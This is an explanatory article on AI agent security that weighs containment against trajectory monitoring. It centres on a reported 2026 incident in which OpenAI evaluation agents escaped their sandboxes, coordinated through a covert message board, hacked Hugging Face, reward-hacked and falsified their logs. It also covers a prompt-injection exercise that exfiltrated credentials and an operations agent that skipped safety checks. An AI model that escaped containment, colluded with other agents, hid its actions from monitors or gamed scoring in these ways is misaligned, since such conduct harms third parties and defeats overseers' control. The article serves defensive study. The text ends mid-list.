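# Containment engineering and long-horizon monitoring: two approaches to AI security and the lab strategies they imply

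## What a lab has to secure when it runs AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions with tools, such as running code, opening files, sending messages or calling online services. The industry has not settled on one definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a similar working description. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, now leave agents working for hours or days, sometimes with passwords and internet access. An agent with that much time and access can do real damage if it makes a mistake, if an outsider interferes with it, or if it pursues its goal by means that nobody approved.

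There are two main approaches to preventing this. Containment engineering limits what an agent can reach or change, whatever it intends. Trajectory-level monitoring reviews the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions to judge what outcome the agent is working toward. The choice between them became urgent in July 2026, with the disclosures in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

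### How an agent works, and where a lab runs one

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop. A person states a task in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, and the software around the model (the harness) carries out the call and returns the result. The model uses the result to pick its next step, and continues until it treats the task as finished. Every action passes through the harness, so it is a natural place to record actions and to stop the agent.

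Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare a report on the last quarter's spending from company files. The agent searches the shared drive, opens a dozen spreadsheets, writes and runs a short program to add up the figures, drafts the report and emails it to a manager. With an ordinary accounting program, an engineer could read the code to find out which files it will open. But nobody laid out the agent's steps beforehand. It makes up its program as it goes, and would make up a different one for a different request. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the model "represents all possible programs at once", which makes it harder to apply security methods designed to analyse one program at a time.

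A lab runs agents in four settings, and the risks differ from one to the next.

The first is training. In reinforcement learning, a lab has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. When the tasks involve tools, the model is already acting as an agent, well before its release. In evaluation, testers give the model tasks to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Some of these tests measure how well the model can break into computer systems, so the test environment has to contain the model while it attempts break-ins. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a model in either setting may not have completed its safety training. A lab therefore has less reason to rely on its good behavior than on a finished model's.

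A lab also has to secure internal use, where its own staff give agents real work such as writing code or running experiments. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it regarded internal use of its most advanced models, along with their reinforcement learning runs, as its highest-risk work because both can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

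In customer products, the data and accounts at stake belong to other people. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one such product, an always-on agent that has its own computer and works across whichever apps the customer connects. A lab can cut a training run off from the internet with some loss of convenience, but an agent meant to handle a customer's mail and calendar would be useless without a connection. The safeguards a lab emphasises therefore depend on where the agent is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, prioritises sandboxed environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for products.

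### What can the agent reach?

Containment takes its vocabulary from ordinary computer security, and some of it is half a century old. In 1975, when many users commonly shared one large machine, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for keeping users and their programs from reading or altering what was not theirs. Two of the paper's ideas matter most here.

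Isolation means separating a system from the networks, data and other systems it does not need. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that under complete isolation, neither information nor control can flow between compartments. The usual modern method is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should keep the effects of code inside it. Complete isolation is of little use to the employee who wants a spending report, because an agent that cannot reach any files cannot write about them. An agent is in effect a borrowed program, and the 1975 paper used "confinement" for the harder problem of letting such a program work on data while making sure it cannot release the data.

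The other idea is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. This limits the harm from honest mistakes as much as from attacks. The report agent could read the finance folder but not the personnel folder. It could create one new document and delete nothing, and its access would end when the report was done.

Such a rule is hard to write for an agent. On an Android phone, as Christodorescu and colleagues explain, a developer knows what an app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's permissions should depend on the user's latest request, and the next request may change them. If the employee follows up with "now compare this with what our competitors spend", the agent needs the web while it still holds everything it read in the finance folder. The same researchers found that, in practice, an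 agent typically has all of its tools available all of the time, even those the task doesn't require.

Egress control is a set of rules on which outside destinations a system may send data to. The report agent, for example, might be allowed to email only people inside the company. These rules matter a good deal because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, to divert it from its task. A supplier's invoice in the finance folder could contain a hidden instruction to forward the company's accounts to a stranger. The Frontier Model Forum passes on a rule of thumb that the risk of theft rises sharply when an agent has private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. Egress control removes the last of these, so the hidden instruction may still mislead the agent, but the agent cannot send the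 accounts to the stranger.

Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. The term leaves out the agent's motives, so if the permissions are the same, the blast radius is the same whether the agent misreads an instruction, is hijacked or was badly trained. The main attraction of containment is that a lab can work out the worst case from a list of permissions without having to understand the model, as long as the list is complete and the software that enforces it works.

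Defense in depth is the usual way to handle the risk that some of that software will not work. It means using several independent safeguards, so that one failure does not cause a breach. OpenAI, for example, designed its newer network controls so that breaking one workload, or one service that supports it, would not by itself open a route to the internet. The safeguards must be independent because two that rely on the same shared service can fail together.

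Security controls can be deterministic or probabilistic, and this distinction explains much of containment's appeal to security engineers. A rule against outside email is deterministic because it gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the text the agent has just read. Monitoring by AI is probabilistic, as when a classifier estimates whether a message looks like an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues note that if a guard makes the right call 99% of the time, a patient attacker can still find the 1% it gets wrong.

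### What is the agent working toward?

Suppose the finance folder also holds the payroll. The report agent is allowed to read the folder, save working notes and send the finished report to the forty managers on its mailing list. It opens the payroll to explain a rise in staff costs, copies the salaries into its notes, and attaches the notes to the report as supporting evidence. The managers now know what their colleagues earn. The agent's permissions allowed every step, but the employee would never have agreed to the result.

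Tighter permissions could have prevented this, since the payroll belonged in another folder, but some tasks do need the sensitive file. Christodorescu and colleagues describe access control as a yes-or-no gate, and once it grants access, it does not govern what the agent does with the contents. Information-flow control addresses that next stage by labeling data and tracking where it travels, but nobody yet knows how to follow the labels precisely through a language model. If the model reads both salaries and office rents, the safe assumption is that all of its output contains salary data, and soon every document in the company carries the same label.

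The other approach is to monitor the whole sequence of an agent's actions. OpenAI observed in July 2026 that many safeguards for AI assistants deal with individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user before sensitive ones. That works tolerably when an assistant takes three steps and stops. The company argued that when an agent works unattended for hours or days, a lab also has to ask "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A check on single actions would let an agent read the payroll, copy it and email it, but a reviewer with the whole record could notice that the agent was about to send salaries to a mailing list and pause it first.

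An agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning and actions on a task. Monitoring means watching that activity, during or after the work, to detect and respond to trouble. The reviewer is often another AI model, because no staff could read everything that thousands of agents produce. The model may alert a person or halt the session itself.

Monitors rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Actions alone can be ambiguous. An agent that opens the payroll might be checking a total or collecting salaries, and its written reasoning may show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that watching the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs, but researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changes in how labs train models could make the reasoning less informative.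 Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) covered safety experts' concern that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, appears to write out less of its reasoning.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. It is a property of the model itself, while containment deals with the model's surroundings and monitoring with its conduct. A well-aligned agent might have left the salaries out even without a rule telling it to. The payroll mishap could come from an agent trying too hard to be thorough, so misalignment need not involve malice.

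One common form is reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by unintended means. A lab might train its report agent by comparing the totals in each report with a file of correct answers. If the agent can find that file, it can earn full marks by copying from it, and training then strengthens the habit of looking for answer files. Reward hacking becomes a security problem fairly easily because the shortcut often involves something the agent was not supposed to touch.

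No single test establishes that a model is aligned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, and the company acknowledges that each has shortcomings. A lab therefore has to decide how much its other safeguards should depend on the results.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The case for containment comes in two strengths, and people often argue about one while they have the other in mind.

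The strong claim is that security fundamentals suffice. If a lab isolates its agents properly, grants them only the privileges they need and controls egress, then even a very capable and badly aligned agent can do only tolerable harm, and judging the purpose of its trajectories is optional. The weak claim is that a lab should put these fundamentals in place before it relies on anything more sophisticated, because they are well understood and limit the damage when everything else fails. Someone can hold the weak claim and still think that trajectory-level monitoring is indispensable.

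Different evidence counts against the strong and weak claims. An agent's escape through a carelessly configured sandbox is little evidence against the strong claim, because its defenders can answer that the lab neglected the fundamentals. But if competent labs keep failing to configure their sandboxes, that answer no longer works, because "properly" is too much to expect. Stronger evidence would be an agent that gets through a well-built boundary by finding a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), or one that does serious harm using only access it needed for its work. The weak claim could be true even if both happened, as long as containment still prevented more harm for the effort than the alternatives did.

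EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. That is evidence against relying only on sandboxes. The strong claim, however, is about combining sandboxes with least privilege and strict egress rules, and the article doesn't show what that combination would achieve.

Supporters of both approaches agree that agents should be monitored. Conventional security has always included logs and alarms for unusual behavior, and the Frontier Model Forum counts both among the established practices for companies that deploy agents. Trajectory-level monitoring adds a judgment about the purpose of an agent's actions. Its supporters also have good reason to want containment, since an agent with unlimited access could finish doing damage before anyone read the alert.

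Many people hold mixed views, and so do the labs, judging by what they build. OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment and security measures as safeguards that reinforce one another. Its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation alongside monitoring of all full trajectories, including chains of thought. Christodorescu and colleagues, who approach the subject from computer security, conclude that the field's traditional principles still apply and can stop many attacks on agents, but don't solve the problems that some attacks pose. People with mixed views still disagree about which safeguard a lab should build first and how much it should trust that safeguard on its own.

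## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the safeguards that failed

Supporters of containment and supporters of trajectory-level monitoring both cite the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software when agents running on those models got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the live systems that serve Hugging Face's users. No person directed them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorization.

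The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag, which proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop the models from doing dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure their full ability.

Two OpenAI models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells to customers, and an unnamed research model that it never meant to release. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. This model powered about 95% of the agents involved, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

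The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a shared internal service that could reach the internet. Nearly everything that went wrong involved this service.

### Warnings in May and June

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On May 8 OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent searched at length for a way around the restriction and failed, but it left a file on the package service in the process. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the package service. By May 26 some of them had used the service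 to reach the internet.

Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, but training continued. OpenAI began training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. That model could read the messages earlier models had left.

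On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This was probably the most damaging of the missed warnings, because the people looking at it already understood most of what was happening.

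The agents overloaded the service, and it went down late on July 4. On July 5 investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and they shut it off. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route to administrator access and withdrew the login that its research workloads had shared. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

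### The intrusion and its discovery

Agents regained internet access within minutes of midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that evening. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by July 13. On July 9, agents took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as an outside base. On July 10, they obtained working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. By the afternoon of July 11, they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

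Sources differ on when the intrusion began because they count different events as its start. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of about 17,600 logged actions, starts on July 9 with the agents' foothold outside the company. OpenAI's technical report starts its account of the intrusion with the credentials of July 10 and dates the compromise of production systems from July 11.

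At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including those coordinating the attack. METR could not establish why, but it suspects that an outside process ended them, since they showed no sign of expecting to run out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13, after activity had already dropped considerably.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with AI that sorts through security alerts, then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the logs. It first tried leading commercial models for the reconstruction, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own machines. By then it knew that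 an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on July 19, unusual activity by accounts tied to the package service set off OpenAI's own alarm. Agents were now working their way into OpenAI's research systems, and they made their biggest gains after the alarm. They read 956 stored secrets that afternoon and took administrator control of a research cluster. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alarm.

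On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. That is how OpenAI discovered that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

### What the agents reached

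Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained a limited amount of internal data, and took production credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging platform. They also copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. In one case they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live software.

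Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. In its July 16 post, the company said it was still checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data, and it advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

The agents also made smaller intrusions against other companies' customers. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. Modal confirmed that its platform was not compromised, although the agents had taken over a customer's application on it.

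The 956 secrets inside OpenAI included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Sabin's (2026) Axios report, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. Agents also created openings that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or on how its products worked. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

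### Why the agents persisted

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could solve their task had little reason to look for help, while stuck agents kept trying other things until they came across the board.

Some of the unsolved tasks may still be solvable. METR cites the benchmark developers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which would be well over 198 tasks. One possible reason for the mismatch is that OpenAI's version of the test accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so some "solved" tasks may have been impossible to solve as intended.

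The agents could have received full marks without attacking Hugging Face, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, yet the agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked.

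To measure their maximum capability, OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and some ran for days. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find and join the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the problem as hard tasks with no safe way to stop. Agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now wants to reward them for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken.

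Training had probably strengthened these habits. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that contributed to the research model and found that agents had become steadily more likely to probe off-limits parts of their environment, particularly when the proper tools were missing or broken. Some were rewarded for it. In one case of reward hacking, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke through a barrier to get the original, copied it and scored well. Agents in the same run also became much more likely to share data with one another through prohibited channels.

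None of this proves that the impossible tasks caused the breach. The 93% figure shows which agents gathered on the board, and nobody has published a comparison run without the broken tasks.

### Four kinds of failure

Containment failed partly because of its design. OpenAI had closed the direct route to the internet but left an indirect one through the package service. Agents in separate sandboxes shared one login to that service and could see one another's activity on it, so they needed no software flaw to create the first message board. They did need flaws to reach the internet, including at least one zero-day in July. The repairs of July 5 and 6 addressed the route that investigators knew about, but agents found another within a day of the restart. On July 19, inside OpenAI's own systems, they exploited a publicly known flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on the affected machine.

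AI monitors reading the agents' chains of thought might have caught their intentions, but OpenAI was not running them in these evaluations. It already used such monitors in many of its training runs and for most of its employees' use of coding agents, and it later estimated that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Ordinary security monitoring was running and produced the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19. OpenAI reports no alert in the eleven days between the agents' return to the internet and the July 19 alarm, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face.

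Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or wrong, but went ahead. One wrote that "we should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused and left, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

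Escalation, which should get a warning to someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it, also failed. One team had seen the message board in late May, and on June 27 responders saw it again and let the run continue. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a break-in to one service, repaired the service and restarted the tests. On August 26, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post that they "should have", which accepts more blame.

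OpenAI may have been warned even earlier. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a *New York Times* investigation published in September. The investigation reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The newspaper viewed the messages, but the employees spoke anonymously, and the published extract does not suggest that they knew about the message board. If the account is right, OpenAI chose to leave the gap in monitoring after employees had questioned it, which is worse than overlooking it.

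### OpenAI's account and the independent investigation

METR and Redwood Research published their findings the same day as OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the main message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

The investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI had set. It focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied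 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to go through most of it. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out deception by its own analysis agents.

The two accounts corroborate each other on what the agents did during the attack, but hardly at all on why OpenAI failed to stop them. Public information about the missed warnings and the monitoring gap comes only from OpenAI's own account and some press reporting.

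METR gives a much richer account of the agents' behavior. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or employees. That is a fair criticism of the technical report, but OpenAI's blog post of the same day quotes the agents at some length.

The accounts also differ on motive. In July, OpenAI said that the models broke in to take test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and its technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal answers. METR emphasizes the search for clues about the scorer, and notes that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI's blog post offers both explanations. METR's explanation seems better supported, since the agents already had the flags.

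OpenAI and METR disagree more seriously about whether agents altered the logs. Agents tried to falsify the logs of their own actions to hide their cheating from a scorer they imagined. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. These were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them remained visible, but METR could not rule out subtler changes that it had missed. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received, and neither organization has said whether they do.

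## The case that security fundamentals are enough

The Hugging Face breach looked familiar to many people in computer security. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research, which advises corporate security teams, saw a massive control failure, and said that what one person describes as "the model escaped the sandbox" another would take as an admission that you built the sandbox wrong. Klonick (2026), a law professor, quotes both men in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* and reaches much the same conclusion, that the models got out "because someone left the door open".

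Behind these verdicts on one incident is a general argument about agents:

1. A boundary works whatever the agent intends. An agent that cannot reach a password cannot leak it.
2. A model's behavior is only ever probable. Training, instructions and AI monitors make harmful actions rarer, but they cannot rule them out.
3. The serious failures so far broke old and well-known security rules.
4. A lab should therefore put its effort into the boundary.

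The first three premises make a good case for the weak claim that the fundamentals come first. The strong claim, that the fundamentals are enough, also needs the premise that a lab can build and maintain a boundary so good that whatever an agent still manages to do will be tolerable. Hardly anyone who makes the argument in public defends that premise, and several of the people who make the argument clearly don't believe the premise.

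### Limits and likelihoods

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account Anthropic published in May 2026, gives some of the clearest figures on how far a lab can rely on a model. On a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or blocks each command in place of the user. The classifier misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

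These are good results, and Anthropic presents them as such, but they are a poor basis for deciding how much access an agent can safely have, because a busy agent takes many actions. If the password never enters the sandbox, its safety doesn't depend on these percentages.

Boundaries can fail too, because they are software, and people make mistakes when they write and configure them. If a deterministic rule has a hole, anyone who finds it can exploit it every time. But engineers can inspect a boundary and fix the hole permanently, which nobody yet knows how to do with a model's judgment.

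An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, comes closest to the strong claim that security fundamentals are enough. It calls controls built on predicting a model's behavior "the wrong approach entirely", because nobody can list everything a capable model might try. On this view, a company can control only the boundary around what the model may do, and something outside the model has to enforce that boundary. Yet the same article recommends monitoring the full chain of an agent's tool calls, which would add little if the boundary were sure to hold.

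### The old rules that OpenAI broke

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) uses OpenAI's technical report to analyze the incident as a security engineer would analyze any other break-in. He traces the escape to the package service that the agents shared. Many of them used the same login, so the service treated them as a single workload. When one agent turned that login into administrator access, it removed the separation for all of them.

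Horatau also points to a mistake in the cleanup. After the first compromise, OpenAI left behind secret material that anyone in the environment could read, and on July 19 a different internal model used it to regain administrator access. Removing everything an intruder leaves behind is one of the oldest rules of incident response.

He concludes that OpenAI had an operational security failure, and that much of what its report presents as the models' capability came from the models and a weak environment together. But he doesn't conclude that a better sandbox would have been enough. Security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years, he writes. The makers of modern ones, such as those in web browsers, assume that attackers will eventually get through, so they rely on defense in depth and monitoring.

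Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, focuses on the harness and its logs. Labs use an agent's logs both to enforce rules during a run and to work out afterwards what happened, and in this case the agents had put false entries in theirs. Haldar recommends ordinary audit practice, in which an independent process keeps an append-only log where the agent can't write to it. Such a log would also have settled the dispute between OpenAI and METR over the logs.

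Haldar also asks why ordinary network traffic monitoring, which any on-call engineer would expect to have, did not catch the agents. He accepts that a researcher may want a permissive harness to measure a model's raw ability. He advises investigators to look hard at the harness "before reaching for an alignment explanation", but he does not rule out that explanation.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, described a sounder design to The Stack, a technology news site. He said agents had no need to reach the package service at all. They could ask a person or another agent for a package, and whoever fetched it would leave it in a read-only location. For high-security tests, he would add a hardware device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, once audited high-risk systems such as those inside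 nuclear power plants, which operators often physically disconnect from the internet. "Sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure," she told Booth in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Her point counts equally against OpenAI's choice of safeguard and the view that a sandbox is the fundamental that matters.

The practitioners agree on what should come first. In the remarks Klonick quotes, Guido and Williams diagnose a failure but don't say what would be enough. Horatau, Haldar and Keirstead all ask for monitoring along with stronger containment. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further than any of them, arguing that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path that nobody had properly closed. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the agents used a zero-day to get out and wrote in their reasoning that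 the attack was wrong.

### Microsoft's operations agent

The breach doesn't show how well containment can work, because OpenAI did it badly. Microsoft has applied containment with some care to its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems and can make changes to live ones. In August 2026, after running the agent in production for a year, Microsoft published *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, in which the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned.

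The case begins with four mistakes the agent made with no attacker involved. When its temporary login expired, it got a new one with a researcher's unwitting help and kept it for later. When asked to interpret a screenshot it had no tool to read, it sent the image to a free service on the public internet. It found a customer's password in some code, quoted it in a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. It shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of the five required safety checks, because the logging service had failed and the situation resembled an earlier one that had turned out fine.

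Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the model writes now runs in its own small virtual machine, separate from the harness, and can contact only approved destinations. Real credentials stay outside that machine. A tool inside it receives a placeholder, which a service at the boundary replaces with a credential valid for one request. The agent also takes on the permissions of the person using it, so a junior employee cannot use it to gain an administrator's access.

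Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge that isolation and hidden credentials do nothing to prevent errors like the agent's shutdown of the virtual machine, because the agent had the authority to shut machines down and used it wrongly. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. This is safe but slow, and it requires the same approval for restarting a test machine as for restarting a critical one. The company is therefore building a separate guard that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design. The guard also makes security depend on judgment again, a step the engineers reached by taking containment as far as they could.

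They do not claim to have finished. An action they had blocked through one tool turned out to be possible through another, and an outside tool could expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it. They have closed both gaps and expect to find more. Customers also may not use the boundaries Microsoft offers. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the same agent recommended the strictest network setting for production use, but the default was "Unrestricted". Microsoft may have changed this since, but a customer who accepted the default that month had much less containment than the August article describes.

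### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic's account is the most useful document for judging the containment argument because it covers three products with different boundaries and describes the downsides of each.

The simplest boundary surrounds the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That code runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and disappears at the end of the session. None of it touches the user's computer, so the blast radius is very small. But the agent can't do very much, because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

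Claude Code has to work on a developer's own machine, where it can read files, run commands and use the network. Anthropic first relied on the developer to supervise it. The agent could read freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

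The 93% figure doesn't establish this by itself. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and Anthropic has not published how many harmful requests people approved. But it also found that experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for the agent going off course. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write longer commands and operate in groups.

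Anthropic's answer was a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can read files and change those in its workspace without asking, and it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. This result helps the case for containment, because a tighter boundary made the product more convenient. However, the figure measures interruptions, not accidents or attacks prevented. When a request does appear, the design still depends on the user to tell a dangerous command from a safe one. Anthropic had also overlooked the period before the sandbox became relevant. Outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which a project's files could take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project.

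Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic reasoned that it could not ask them to judge commands they don't understand. So it gave the product a full virtual machine, in effect a separate computer inside the user's own, which can access only the folders the user selects. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. A compromised agent could still ruin the files in those folders, but it can't reach anything else until the user connects other services.

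The virtual machine was the strongest of the three boundaries, and it caused the most trouble. If it failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only the code the agent runs inside. Corporate customers also complained that the security software on their computers could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. In Cowork, better isolation made monitoring harder, so a lab that wants both has to design for both from the start, although supporters of containment often present monitoring as something a lab can add at any time.

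### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, Anthropic tested its own staff. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email asking for help running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like ordinary work instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. The testers then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

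Anthropic's defenses against prompt injection look for instructions that don't come from the user. In this case the user had supplied the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. It concluded that only limits in the environment would have worked, by blocking the agent from sending data to unknown destinations and from accessing the credentials file.

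The exercise strongly supports the premise that a boundary works regardless of what the agent intends, since this agent intended to be helpful. It is weaker evidence about how often such tricks work on Claude, because all 25 runs used one prompt that the researcher had written to succeed, so 96% is not a general failure rate. The word "only" may also be too strong. Sending credentials to a stranger is odd no matter who asks, and a monitor that judged the action instead of the source of the instruction might have flagged it. Anthropic does not report trying such a monitor.

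Anthropic does not treat the environment as sufficient either. Its rule is to design for containment first and then steer the model's behavior, with defenses that "overlap and complement each other". In another of its cases, data left through a destination that the egress rules allowed. Anthropic writes that some risk will always remain. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the possible blast radius too large for release.

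### Regulating the door

Klonick believes that OpenAI described its control failure in a way that advertised the power of its models, and that lawmakers who accept the description will pick the wrong remedy. Her example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

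"Congress should regulate the door," she writes, and she proposes four measures:

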